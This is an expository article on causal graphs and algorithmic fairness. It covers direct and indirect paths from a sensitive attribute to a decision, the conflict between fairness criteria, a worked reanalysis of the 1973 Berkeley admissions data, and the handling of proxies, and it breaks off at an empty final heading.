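# Causal graphs of discrimination: hidden-variable models and direct paths from a sensitive attribute to a decision

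## Causal graphs and fairness criteria: the background

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow stands for a direct causal influence of one variable on another. Researchers who study discrimination use these graphs to describe how a characteristic such as race or sex comes to correlate with a decision about a job, a loan or bail. Much of the work comes from machine learning, where a program trained on past decisions can reproduce any discrimination in them.

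A hypothetical firm keeps a file on its past applicants. Its recruiters marked 60% of the men and 40% of the women as suitable. The *sensitive attribute*, S, is sex, with S = 0 for men and S = 1 for women. The *recorded decision*, D, is the recruiters' mark, with D = 1 for "suitable".

The gap may have arisen because the recruiters treated women differently from men with the same experience. The graph for this explanation has an arrow S → D, the *direct path*, and an arrow into D from experience, which is one of the recorded *features*, X. Alternatively, the recruiters may have treated equally experienced people alike, but fewer of the women had the experience. Experience is then a *mediator*, M, a feature that S influences and that in turn influences D, and the graph is S → M → D. A third possibility is that equal shares of men and women were suitable, but the file is wrong about who deserved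 a yes, in ways that differ by sex. The graph is then D_f → D ← S, where D_f is the *hidden fair decision*, a variable that nobody recorded.

All three can produce exactly the same gap:

| Account | Graph | Men marked suitable | Women marked suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different treatment | S → D ← X | 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.6 | 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Different experience | S → M → D | 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
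| Distorted record | D_f → D ← S | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.4 |

In each sum, the fractions are the shares of the group with and without experience, and the decimals are the chances of a yes for each. In the last row, the fractions are the shares who did and did not deserve a yes. The distorted-record graph overlaps with the different-treatment graph because it also contains the arrow S → D, but it adds the claim that every mark has an underlying right answer.

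Real cases mix these structures. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, draw them for police searches. In their first graph, race influences certain characteristics of a person, and those characteristics influence whether the person carries contraband. They label this path fair. If officers also search people because of their race, the graph gains a direct arrow from race to the search. A dataset that records who was searched, instead of who had contraband, then gives a classifier a label that race directly influences. A similar concern about labels motivates *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020). Courts want to know who will reoffend, but the data record who was arrested again.

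### Bayesian networks and the causal reading

The mathematics under these drawings is the Bayesian network. It consists of a directed graph without cycles and, for every node, a probability distribution for that node given its *parents*, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying these distributions together gives the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. For the different-experience graph the product is

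P(S, M, D) = P(S) P(M | S) P(D | M).

If half the applicants are women, the probability that an applicant is a woman who has experience and gets a yes is 1/2 × 1/3 × 0.8, or about 13%.

Any joint distribution of S, M and D factorises as P(S) P(M | S) P(D | S, M). The chain S → M → D has no arrow from S to D, so its last factor is P(D | M). The assumptions of a Bayesian network therefore lie in its missing arrows. If the three variables are binary, their joint distribution has seven free parameters, but the chain needs only five (one for S, two for M, two for D). Adding the arrow S → D brings the count back to seven, so the graph with all three arrows fits any data on these variables.

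So far the direction of an arrow has no causal meaning. Because P(S) P(D | S) equals P(D) P(S | D), the networks S → D and D → S can represent the same joint distribution, even though the decision cannot change an applicant's sex. The causal reading adds an assumption about what happens when someone intervenes. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) treats each link between parents and child as an autonomous mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same. For example, if the firm retrained its recruiters, P(D | M) would change but P(M | S) would not.

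According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a list of variables. Suppose the recruiters marked women down because interviewers had given them lower scores. A graph that omits interview scores shows this influence as a direct arrow, S → D, while a graph that includes them shows a path from S to D through the scores. Similarly, in Chiappa and Isaac's graph for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for American defendants, the direct arrow from race to recorded reoffending represents an influence that runs through neighbourhood, a variable missing from the data.

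### Chains, forks and colliders

A graph also determines which variables must be independent of one another, and three small patterns do most of the work.

In the simplest case, the chain S → M → D, sex correlates with the recruiters' mark because women in this example are less likely to have the experience that makes a yes more likely. The correlation disappears if we look only at experienced applicants, since 80% of both men and women in that group have a yes. Statisticians call this restriction *conditioning* on M, and it blocks the path.

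A fork has a common cause in the middle. Chiappa and Isaac give the example of a hiring decision, D, in which the sensitive attribute, S, is religious belief. Education, E, influences both, so the graph is S ← E → D. Belief and hiring correlate even though neither affects the other. Conditioning on education removes the correlation, just as conditioning on the mediator did in the chain.

Colliders, where two arrows meet head to head, behave the opposite way. Conditioning on one creates a correlation that was absent before. In D_f → D ← S, deserving a yes and being a woman are independent among all applicants but correlated among those who got a yes. In the table, every woman marked suitable deserved it, but only five in six of the men did. Women faced a stricter standard, so being marked suitable is stronger evidence that a woman deserved it than that a man did.

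This can do real damage when a model uses a collider as an input. Chiappa and Isaac imagine a music degree with one test at the start and another at the end. Musical aptitude, which nobody records, raises both scores. Discriminatory marking lowers women's scores on the first test only. Write U for aptitude, X for the first score and D for the final one, and the graph is S → X ← U → D. Sex and final score are independent, since the only path between them is blocked at X. Now let a model predict the final score from the first. In the linear version of the example,

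X = αS + βU and D = γU,

with S and U independent and scaled to have a mean square of one. The least-squares prediction from X alone is R = γβX / (α² + β²), and because X contains αS, the discrimination in the first test passes straight into the prediction. A model that sees both X and S arrives at R = (γ/β)(X − αS), which is exactly γU. It has used the student's sex to undo the unfair marking. Hiding S from the model, the policy that many people would try first, is the worse choice here. Outside linear models, Chiappa and Isaac warn, nothing guarantees that adding S removes the dependence.

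The general rule for larger graphs is called *d-separation*. Two variables are independent given a set Z of other variables if every path between them is closed. A path can follow arrows forwards or backwards. It is closed if it contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. A node's descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards.

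An open path allows a correlation but does not guarantee one, because two open paths can cancel. If the women in the file had more experience than the men, and the recruiters marked the women down by just enough to offset it, equal shares of women and men would get a yes even though there is a direct arrow from S to D.

### Structural equations, interventions and hidden variables

A conditional distribution gives the odds for each value of a variable. A structural equation goes further and computes the value itself from the parents and a *background variable*, U, which stands for all the unobserved causes. For a graph with both a direct arrow and a mediator, and with D for the moment a numerical rating, a linear set of equations would be

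S = U_S

M = aS + U_M

D = bS + cM + U_D

with constants a, b and c. Moving S from 0 to 1 changes the rating by b along the direct path and by a × c through experience, so by b + ac in all.

An *intervention* in equations like these replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed), so with the gas at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If some outside means sets the flame to 1, that value replaces the flame's equation and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because the effects of an intervention only follow the direction of the arrows.

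The notation do(S = s) means an intervention that sets the sensitive attribute S to s. This differs from conditioning on S = s, as the religious-belief example shows with some invented figures. Suppose half the applicants are highly educated, 20% of these are religious against 80% of the rest, and the employer hires 70% of the highly educated and 30% of the rest. Then P(D = 1 | S = s) is 38% for religious applicants and 62% for the others. Under do(S = s), the arrow from education to belief is removed, so half the applicants are still highly educated whatever s is, and the hiring rate is 50% in both cases. Belief has no causal effect on hiring in this graph, and the 24-point gap comes entirely from education.

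No employer can run that intervention on a person's religion or sex, so the answer has to come from the graph together with recorded data. For the fork the formula is

P(D = 1 | do(S = s)) = Σ_e P(D = 1 | S = s, E = e) P(E = e).

The adjustment formula compares people within each level of education (E), then averages over the levels. It holds whenever E is not an effect of S and blocks every *back-door path*, a path from S to D that begins with an arrow pointing into S.

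The formula cannot be used if nobody recorded education. Education is then a *hidden common cause*, which many authors represent with a double-headed arrow, S ↔ D. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's convention, a graph without double-headed arrows means that there are no hidden common causes, which is a strong assumption for personnel data. When there are hidden common causes, the observed distribution often does not determine the causal effect, however many applicants the data include. The effect is then not *identifiable*, meaning that two sets of equations can produce the same observed distribution but imply different causal effects.

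Some statisticians prefer to express this in terms of *potential outcomes*, the decisions a person would receive under S = 0 and under S = 1. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) treats potential outcomes, structural models and causal graphs as three frameworks, and describes structural models as distinguished by the idea that mechanisms stay the same under intervention. For most of what follows, the choice among the three is a matter of convenience.

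### Three statistical criteria

Suppose the firm trains a model on its file and wants to know whether the model is fair. The *model output*, R, equals 1 when the model recommends hiring. Three fairness criteria dominate the literature, and all compare frequencies between groups.

*Demographic parity* requires R to be independent of S:

P(R = 1 | S = 0) = P(R = 1 | S = 1).

Demographic parity requires the model to recommend the same share of men and women. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to this criterion on two grounds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a firm could satisfy it by picking qualified men and unqualified women at the same rate. Second, when the recorded decision or outcome D correlates with the sensitive attribute S, the criterion rules out the perfect predictor R = D, even if D records what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

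They propose *equalized odds* instead, which requires R to be independent of S among people with the same D:

P(R = 1 | D = d, S = 0) = P(R = 1 | D = d, S = 1), for d = 0 and d = 1.

With d = 1 this equalises the true positive rate, the share of suitable people whom the model recommends. With d = 0 it equalises the false positive rate, the share of unsuitable people whom it recommends. Keeping only the condition for d = 1 gives a weaker criterion that Hardt and colleagues call *equal opportunity*.

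*Calibration* swaps the roles of R and D:

P(D = 1 | R = r, S = 0) = P(D = 1 | R = r, S = 1), for every value r.

A given output must mean the same thing for a woman as for a man. When R is a score between 0 and 1, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version in which the score must also be correct as a probability. Of the women with a score of 0.7, 70% should have D = 1, and likewise for the men.

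Equalized odds and calibration both use D as the standard of correctness. A model that copied the firm's file without error would therefore satisfy both, whichever of the three accounts of the file is true.

### Why equalized odds and calibration conflict

Each criterion sounds like something a fair model ought to satisfy, and it is natural to ask for all of them. In general that is impossible when the groups' recorded rates differ. Suppose the firm's model satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate t = 0.8 and a false positive rate f = 0.2 for both sexes. Write p for the share of a group with D = 1, which is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. By Bayes' theorem the share of recommended people in that group who are recorded as suitable is

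P(D = 1 | R = 1) = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

For men the fraction is 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86%. For women it is 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. A recommendation is less likely to be correct for a woman than for a man, so calibration fails. Chiappa and Isaac give the same derivation in general form. They set the two fractions equal and cancel terms, which leaves the requirement that p be the same in both groups. The cancelling assumes that t and f are both above zero. Without that assumption there is one useful exception, a model that makes no errors.

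Demographic parity fails for this model too. It recommends 56% of the men and 44% of the women.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the result for scores. In place of equal error rates they ask for *balance*: people with D = 1 should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people with D = 0. Their theorem is that calibration and both balance conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates (the same p) or the data allow perfect prediction. A few lines of algebra show why. Call the average score x among people with D = 1 and y among people with D = 0. Calibration in their stricter sense makes the average score in each group equal to p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

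(1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

Balance makes x and y the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y = 0 and x = 1, that is, when every suitable person scores 1 and every unsuitable person scores 0. Accepting approximate fairness helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that data that nearly meet all three conditions must be close to one of the two special cases.

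The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. But p is a recorded rate, which can differ from the true rate. If the distorted-record account of the firm is correct, half of the men and half of the women deserved a yes, so the groups' true rates are equal. The conflict would then come partly from the recruiters' marks.

### What each criterion requires

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of the output, the recorded decision and the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are all oblivious. When the three variables are binary, eight probabilities, one for each combination of values, determine whether a model satisfies these criteria. An auditor can estimate these probabilities accurately from a reasonably large sample, without access to the model's workings or features,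 which companies often keep secret. Hardt and colleagues also consider it an advantage that oblivious criteria avoid causal assumptions about particular features.

However, the numbers have to describe the real population. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has one yes-or-no feature. In group S = 1, it gives people a probability of 0.8 if they have the feature and 0.3 if they don't. In group S = 0, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second have the feature, the average predictions are 0.65 and 0.52, so demographic parity fails. Someone who wrongly assumed that half of each group had the feature would compute 0.55 for both and conclude that demographic parity holds.

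Other questions about the firm can't be answered from the eight numbers. Whether sex influences the mark directly or only through experience depends on which arrows exist, and so does the size of the influence along each path. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's R would have the same distribution had that person's S been different. Checking this generally takes assumptions about the structural equations as well as the graph. Anyone who applies such a criterion has to supply the graph and defend it. Chiappa and Isaac argue for doing so, but concede that reasonable assumptions about the graph's structure can be hard to find.

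## A direct arrow from the sensitive attribute to the decision

The arrow S → D means that the decision D differs for at least some pairs of applicants who differ in S but have the same value for every other cause of D in the graph, including the background variables. In Chiappa and Isaac's graph of college admissions, the other causes are qualifications and choice of department. The arrow from gender to admission then means that a college can treat a man and a woman differently even though they have the same qualifications and apply to the same department.

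An influence is direct only relative to the variables in the graph, as with the firm's interview scores. In the best-known example, from the University of California, Berkeley, an arrow changed when researchers added a variable.

### Berkeley, 1973

Berkeley made decisions on 12,763 applications for graduate study starting in autumn 1973. It admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men, about 44%, and 1,494 of 4,321 women, about 35%. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell asked whether the gap was due to discrimination, which they defined as decisions influenced by the applicant's sex when sex was irrelevant to the qualifications for entry.

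When the graph contains only sex and the decision, the arrow S → D accounts for the whole gap in admissions. Bickel and his co-authors calculated that Berkeley had admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if men and women had had equal chances. Individual departments made most of the decisions, so they looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could compare, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of 26 women, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, a total shortfall of 64 men.

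The shortfall arose because men and women had applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and they tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. With department as the mediator M, the graph has two paths, S → M → D and S → D. Bickel and colleagues recalculated the expected number of women by multiplying each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied to it. This gave 1,433 women. The departments had admitted 1,493, a surplus of 60 instead of the shortfall of 277 found earlier.

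This calculation assumes, as Bickel and colleagues state, that men and women applying to the same field were equally qualified. They had no data on qualifications. If the women who applied to engineering were stronger than the men, equal admission rates there would conceal discrimination against women. The statistician William Kruskal also objected that a hidden common cause of department and admission, such as state of residence, could make the comparison within departments misleading. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) takes up this objection. If there is no such hidden cause, the recorded data are enough to measure the direct path.

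### Controlled and natural direct effects

The *controlled direct effect* is the effect of changing S while an intervention holds the mediator at a chosen value:

CDE(m) = P(D = 1 | do(S = 1), do(M = m)) − P(D = 1 | do(S = 0), do(M = m)).

There is one such number for each department. Without hidden common causes, it's just the women's admission rate in that department minus the men's.

A single figure for the whole university requires a choice about which departments people apply to. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, lets everyone keep the value of the mediator that they would have had anyway. Write M₁ for the department that a person would choose as a woman, and D(0, M₁) for the decision if that department then treated the person as a man. The *natural direct effect*, starting from women, is

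NDE(1 → 0) = P(D(0, M₁) = 1) − P(D(1, M₁) = 1).

NDE(1 → 0) describes the case where every woman applies to the department she would have chosen anyway but writes "male" on the form. In NDE(0 → 1), men keep their departments and write "female".

The controlled and natural direct effects can differ. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero for this patient, because without the drug he takes no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect when he does take aspirin is not zero. Similarly, suppose one university department rejects every woman, and women have therefore stopped applying to it. The controlled direct effect for that department is large, but the natural direct effect with women as the baseline gives the department no weight.

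The natural effect is also harder to establish. Even a perfect experiment is generally not enough, because an experimenter can't see which department the same person would choose both as a man and as a woman. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four conditions under which ordinary data suffice. For the Berkeley graph, three of them rule out hidden common causes of sex and admission, of department and admission, and of sex and department. The fourth requires the decision a person would get as a man in a given department to be independent of the department that person would choose as a woman. Nobody can test this directly, because no one applies both as a man and as a woman.

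All four conditions hold if the structural equations for S, M and D have independent background variables. Pearl's *mediation formula* then gives the natural direct effect from recorded frequencies:

NDE(1 → 0) = Σ_m [P(D = 1 | S = 0, M = m) − P(D = 1 | S = 1, M = m)] P(M = m | S = 1).

The bracket is the gap between men and women in one department, and the last factor is the share of women who applied there. Swapping the zeros and ones gives NDE(0 → 1).

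### The calculation for six departments

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, labelled A to F. The last column shows the controlled direct effect, calculated by subtraction from those figures.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
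| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 points |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |

Together, these departments admitted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. This 14-point gap is wider than the campus-wide gap.

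Starting from women, the mediation formula gives, in percentage points,

NDE(1 → 0) = (−20 × 108 − 5 × 25 + 3 × 593 − 2 × 375 + 4 × 393 − 1 × 341) / 1,835 ≈ 0.

If the departments had treated the women as men, practically the same share of women would have got in. Under the assumptions of the graph, the 14-point gap is therefore due to where women applied. Starting from men, the result is different:

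NDE(0 → 1) = (20 × 825 + 5 × 560 − 3 × 325 + 2 × 417 − 4 × 191 + 1 × 373) / 2,691 ≈ 7.

If the departments had treated the men as women, the men's admission rate would have risen by 7 points, to about 51.5%.

Both answers are correct. They differ because of department A, which favoured women by 20 points and received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's. Its gap is about five standard errors, clearly too big to be chance, while none of the other five departments has a gap much above one. Bickel and colleagues thought that most of the departments that favoured women were trying to make up for a long-standing shortage of them. That would fit department A, where women were only 12% of applicants, but the gap could also have arisen because the few women who applied were unusually strong.

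### When opposite effects cancel

The average effect for women is zero because effects in different departments cancel out. If women had been treated as men, they would have lost about 34 places in departments A, B, D and F and gained about 34 in C and E. Most of those smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the effects of real discrimination can also cancel out in an average.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two departments. History admits 60 of the men and 40 of the women, and physics admits 40 of the men and 60 of the women. The controlled direct effect is −20 points in history and +20 in physics. Half the applicants of each sex chose each department, so

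NDE(0 → 1) = 1/2 × (−20) + 1/2 × 20 = 0.

The natural direct effect starting from women is also zero, as is the overall gap between the sexes. Bickel and colleagues similarly warned that their difference between expected and actual admissions could be zero even if one department excluded women and another excluded men.

Calculating the effect from both starting points helps a little. With only two departments, and men and women divided between them in different proportions, both natural effects can be zero only if both departments treat the sexes the same. With three or more departments, both effects can be zero even if some departments treat the sexes differently.

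Bhadane and colleagues avoid the averaging by requiring that men and women have the same chance of admission in each department, so that D is independent of S given M. The graph implies this independence when there is no direct arrow. They say that the analysis by Bickel and colleagues did not find enough evidence to reject it. But two tests in that analysis combined the results of 85 departments, regardless of which sex each department favoured. If sex and admission had been unrelated within every department, results this extreme would have had a probability of 29 in 1,000 on one test and 6 in 10,000 on the other. Under the graph's assumptions, this is decent evidence for a direct arrow at Berkeley in 1973, whose effect on balance favoured women.

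Even equal admission rates in every department don't prove that the arrow is absent, because a missing arrow is a claim about each individual and rates can only provide evidence about groups. If each file goes at random to one of two readers, one of whom admits only men and the other only women, every department admits half the men and half the women. Every controlled direct effect is then zero, although sex determines the outcome of every application once the reader is chosen. Bhadane and colleagues construct a case of this kind with coin flips.

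### Leaving S out of the model

An organisation that uses a model for its decisions can remove S from the inputs, a policy known as *fairness through unawareness*. If the model output is R = f(M), two people with the same M get the same R whatever their sex. The model has no direct path from S to R, so its controlled and natural direct effects are zero.

A model trained on the six Berkeley departments, with department as its only input, would predict each department's overall admission rate. In department A, it would predict about 64% for everyone, while the actual rates were 62% for men and 82% for women. Across all six departments, the average prediction would be 45.1% for men and 29.5% for women. The gap between the sexes would grow from about 14 points to more than 15, because leaving out sex removes the direct path, which had mostly helped women, but keeps the path through department.

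Removing S can also fail to remove the effects of direct discrimination in the training data. Recall the hypothetical firm whose recruiters treated equally experienced men and women differently. They marked 80% of experienced men as suitable but only 60% of experienced women. Now suppose the file also records whether an applicant belonged to a certain sports club, W, which 90% of the women and 10% of the men had joined. The recruiters paid no attention to it, and membership has nothing to do with experience. If the firm has equal numbers of male and female applicants, a model trained without S learns the following rates for experienced people:

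Members: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62

Non-members: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78

The average prediction is then 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.636 for experienced women and 0.764 for experienced men. Almost 13 points of the original 20-point gap remain. The club did not affect the recruiters' marks, but the model uses it because it carries information about sex. The direct path S → D in the training data has become the indirect path S → W → R in the model.

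The obvious remedy is to remove the club as well. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call variables like this *proxies*, and require that an intervention on the proxy should leave the distribution of R unchanged. They prove that removing a proxy from the inputs is sufficient if the proxy does not influence any of the remaining features. Otherwise its influence can return through those features. Suppose interviewers saw the club on applicants' CVs and gave its members lower scores. In a linear version,

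X = aS + bW + U_X and R = kX + lW,

where X is the interview score. Changing W from 0 to 1 changes R by kb + l. Removing W from the model sets l to zero and leaves kb in place. A model that keeps W can set l = −kb and cancel the influence completely. As with the music test, the model needs the information in order to undo its effect.

Hiding S from human decision-makers raises the same problem. Pearl considers a law that forbids employers from asking about gender. If nothing else in the application reveals it, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women must arise through their qualifications. That condition is hard to meet, because a name or a school can reveal an applicant's gender.

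### Disparate treatment

American employment law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The direct arrow is the closest causal counterpart of disparate treatment. Pearl quotes *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), in which a federal appeals court said that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Pearl regards the natural direct effect for one person as a literal translation of this test.

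The mediation formula, however, gives an average over many people, so a woman whom the history department rejected in the example above could have a good case even though the university's natural direct effect is zero. The test also depends on what counts as "everything else". If "everything else" includes sports club membership, the model without S passes, because changing only an applicant's sex doesn't change its output.

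Another difference is that disparate treatment usually requires intent, while an arrow can represent a prejudice the recruiter is unaware of. Conversely, an employer might adopt a neutral-looking requirement to keep women out. That is intentional discrimination, but a graph that includes the requirement shows only an indirect path from sex to hiring.

In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2024) define a *bias* as an unjustified direct causal effect, whether implicit or explicit and regardless of intent. They define a *disparity* as a direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias. They argue that data can't settle whether an effect is justified, because that is an ethical question. A breast-screening programme that invites only women has a direct arrow from sex to invitation, but few people would object to it.

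Their definitions separate two ways an insurer might turn away Black customers. If the insurer uses race itself, there is a racial bias in insurance. If it refuses, without justification, to insure certain postal areas where mostly Black people live, there is a location bias that produces a racial disparity. They apply the same reasoning to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which a company required a high-school diploma. Race affected who had a diploma, and the diploma affected who got the job, so the graph needs no direct arrow from race to hiring. The US Supreme Court still found the requirement unlawful because the company's business did not justify it, so removing the direct arrow is not enough to satisfy the law.

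### Experiments that change only a name

Audit experiments come close to the court's test. Researchers send out applications that are identical except for the name, some with a man's and some with a woman's, and compare the responses. They assign the names at random, so the name and the response have no hidden common cause. The rest of the application is held fixed, so the difference in average response is the controlled direct effect of the name.

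In *Science Faculty's Subtle Gender Biases Favor Male Students* (2012), science professors assessed the same student application under a male or female name. Both male and female professors rated the student as less competent and less hireable when the name was female. They also offered the supposed woman a lower salary and were less willing to mentor her, as Discover's *Scientists, Your Gender Bias Is Showing* reports. This is much stronger evidence of a direct path than the Berkeley figures, because it doesn't require assuming that the men and women were equally qualified. However, the study tested only one set of qualifications, and professors might respond differently to a much stronger or weaker student. It also changed a name rather than a person's sex, which matters to those who doubt that sex can be a cause at all.

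The researchers also found that professors were less likely to hire the female student because they viewed her as less competent. Unlike the names, the competence ratings were not assigned at random, so this finding again depends on an assumption about hidden common causes. If the finding is right, a graph that includes perceived competence, C, has the path S → C → D in place of some or all of the direct arrow. On Traag and Waltman's definitions, the bias would then be in the competence rating, and hiring would show a disparity. The professors would still have discriminated just as much, since the two students' applications were the same.

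## Indirect paths through features

A decision can depend on a sensitive attribute S even if nobody who makes it looks at S, because S influences other facts about a person. In the lending example Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) use in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, race (S) has a direct arrow to the loan decision (D) and two indirect paths, S → income → D and S → zip code → D. They accept the path through income, because a lender can reasonably refuse someone who earns too little. They count the path through zip code as discrimination unless the lender has a good reason to use it. Refusing loans by area is known as redlining.

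The difference between these two paths is moral. Nabi and Shpitser (2017) point out in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* that a physical fitness test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. Suppose a construction firm and an accountancy firm both hire everyone who passes such a test, and at each firm 60% of the men and 20% of the women pass. The two firms' data are identical, and the path S → test → D lowers women's chances by 40 percentage points at each. A larger sample would make that figure more precise but wouldn't show which firm is acting unfairly.

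Whether an indirect path is fair can also depend on what causes the feature it passes through. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) consider the influence of sex on Berkeley admissions through choice of department to be fair in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. Someone could reasonably disagree if women avoided a department because it had a record of rejecting them. Including this record in the graph would show why they stayed away, but people would still have to decide whether that makes the path unfair.

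### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues ask us to judge variables instead of paths, which is less work. A *resolving variable* is one that S influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as income in the loan example. Its opposite is a *proxy*, a variable such as the sports club or a zip code that should not affect the model output R.

Most variables in a large dataset will be labelled neither resolving nor proxy, so they need a default, and Kilbertus and colleagues describe two. On the sceptical view, every directed path from S to R is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. They call the presence of a suspect path *unresolved discrimination* and prove that statistical criteria cannot in general detect it. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

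Suppose the lender also records each applicant's phone brand. A sceptic would exclude it from the model until someone justified using it, while a benevolent critic would allow it until someone objected. If there are hundreds of such features, people are unlikely to debate each one, so the choice of default determines whether most of them are used.

The direct arrow contains neither a resolving variable nor a proxy, so by default the sceptic rejects it and the benevolent critic allows it. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because a recruiter usually learns an applicant's sex or race from something like a name or a face, which a critic can label as a proxy.

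A path may contain both a resolving variable and a proxy. If income determines where people can afford to live, the lender's graph has the path S → income → zip code → D. The sceptic accepts this path because income resolves it, while the benevolent critic rejects it because zip code is a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that a full treatment would judge every path separately, but consider this tedious in practice.

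### Cancelling the influence of a proxy

Members of the sports club described earlier got lower interview scores. With P for membership, the proxy, and X for the interview score, the linear example from Kilbertus and colleagues is X = αS + βP + U_X and R = λ_X X + λ_P P. As before, the influence of the club on R cancels if λ_P = −βλ_X. The model becomes R = λ_X(X − βP), where λ_X can be chosen freely in training. For example, suppose interviewers take 5 points off for membership (β = −5) and the model gives the interview score a weight of 2. The deduction then lowers a member's R by 10, so the weight on membership must be +10 to offset it.

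Sex still affects the result through the path S → X → R. If women score 2 points lower in interviews for reasons unrelated to the club (α = −2), the output for them is 4 points lower on average. The path contains no proxy, so this influence is permissible under the benevolent view.

The correction depends on a good estimate of β. Comparing the average scores of members and non-members of the same sex gives the correct value, −5, as long as membership and scores have no hidden common cause. Comparing all members with all non-members gives a biased estimate, because S influences both membership and scores. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and 90% of the women and 10% of the men are in the club, the average gap is −5 − 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −6.6 points. Using this figure would set the weight on membership at 13.2, and joining the club would then raise an applicant's output by 3.2 points.

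Suppose experience, E, replaces the club and is labelled as resolving, so that the interview score is X = αS + βE + U_X. A sceptic then has the harder task of removing the path S → X → R while keeping the influence of experience, including the part that runs through the interview. If the model can't use S, the only systematic way to remove the path is to give the interview score a weight of zero, which also discards everything legitimate in it. If the model can use S, it can give S a weight of −αλ_X, or +4 in this example, and keep the score. Kilbertus and colleagues ran no experiments with either procedure.

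### Path-specific effects

A *path-specific effect* measures how much S influences D along a chosen set of paths. We calculate it by changing S along those paths and leaving it at its baseline value along all others. The natural direct effect is the special case in which the set contains only the arrow S → D. If the set contains every path from S to D, the result is the total effect.

Nabi and Shpitser imagine an agency that hires construction workers. They think that neither an applicant's gender nor her children should count against her, but that the agency may reasonably test her strength. Here is a linear version with invented numbers, where M is years spent at home raising children, W is the score on the strength test and D is the agency's rating:

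M = 2S + U_M

W = −10S − M + U_W

D = 50 − 3S − 2M + 0.5W + U_D

With S = 1 for women, the effect along each path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows:

| Path | Effect of being a woman on the rating |
|---|---|
| S → D | −3 |
| S → M → D | 2 × (−2) = −4 |
| S → M → W → D | 2 × (−1) × 0.5 = −1 |
| S → W → D | (−10) × 0.5 = −5 |

If the direct path and both paths through M are unfair, the unfair effect is −3 − 4 − 1 = −8 points. The other 5 points of the 13-point gap come from the strength test alone.

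Multiplication works only for linear equations. For a yes-or-no decision and a graph with the same arrows and no hidden common causes, the unfair effect is

Σ_{m,w} P(D = 1 | S = 1, m, w) P(w | S = 0, m) P(m | S = 1) − P(D = 1 | S = 0).

The sum describes an applicant whom the agency treats as a woman and who has spent as many years at home as a woman would, but who is as strong as a man with that many years at home. The last term is the success rate for men.

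Zhang and colleagues note that in nonlinear models, the effects of separate paths may not add up to their joint effect. Suppose a lender refuses only Black applicants from one zip code. Such an applicant would get the loan if the lender thought he was white, or if he had a different zip code. Each change alone has an effect of one loan, so the separate effects add up to two, but making both changes would still get him only one loan.

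### When data cannot fix the effect of a path

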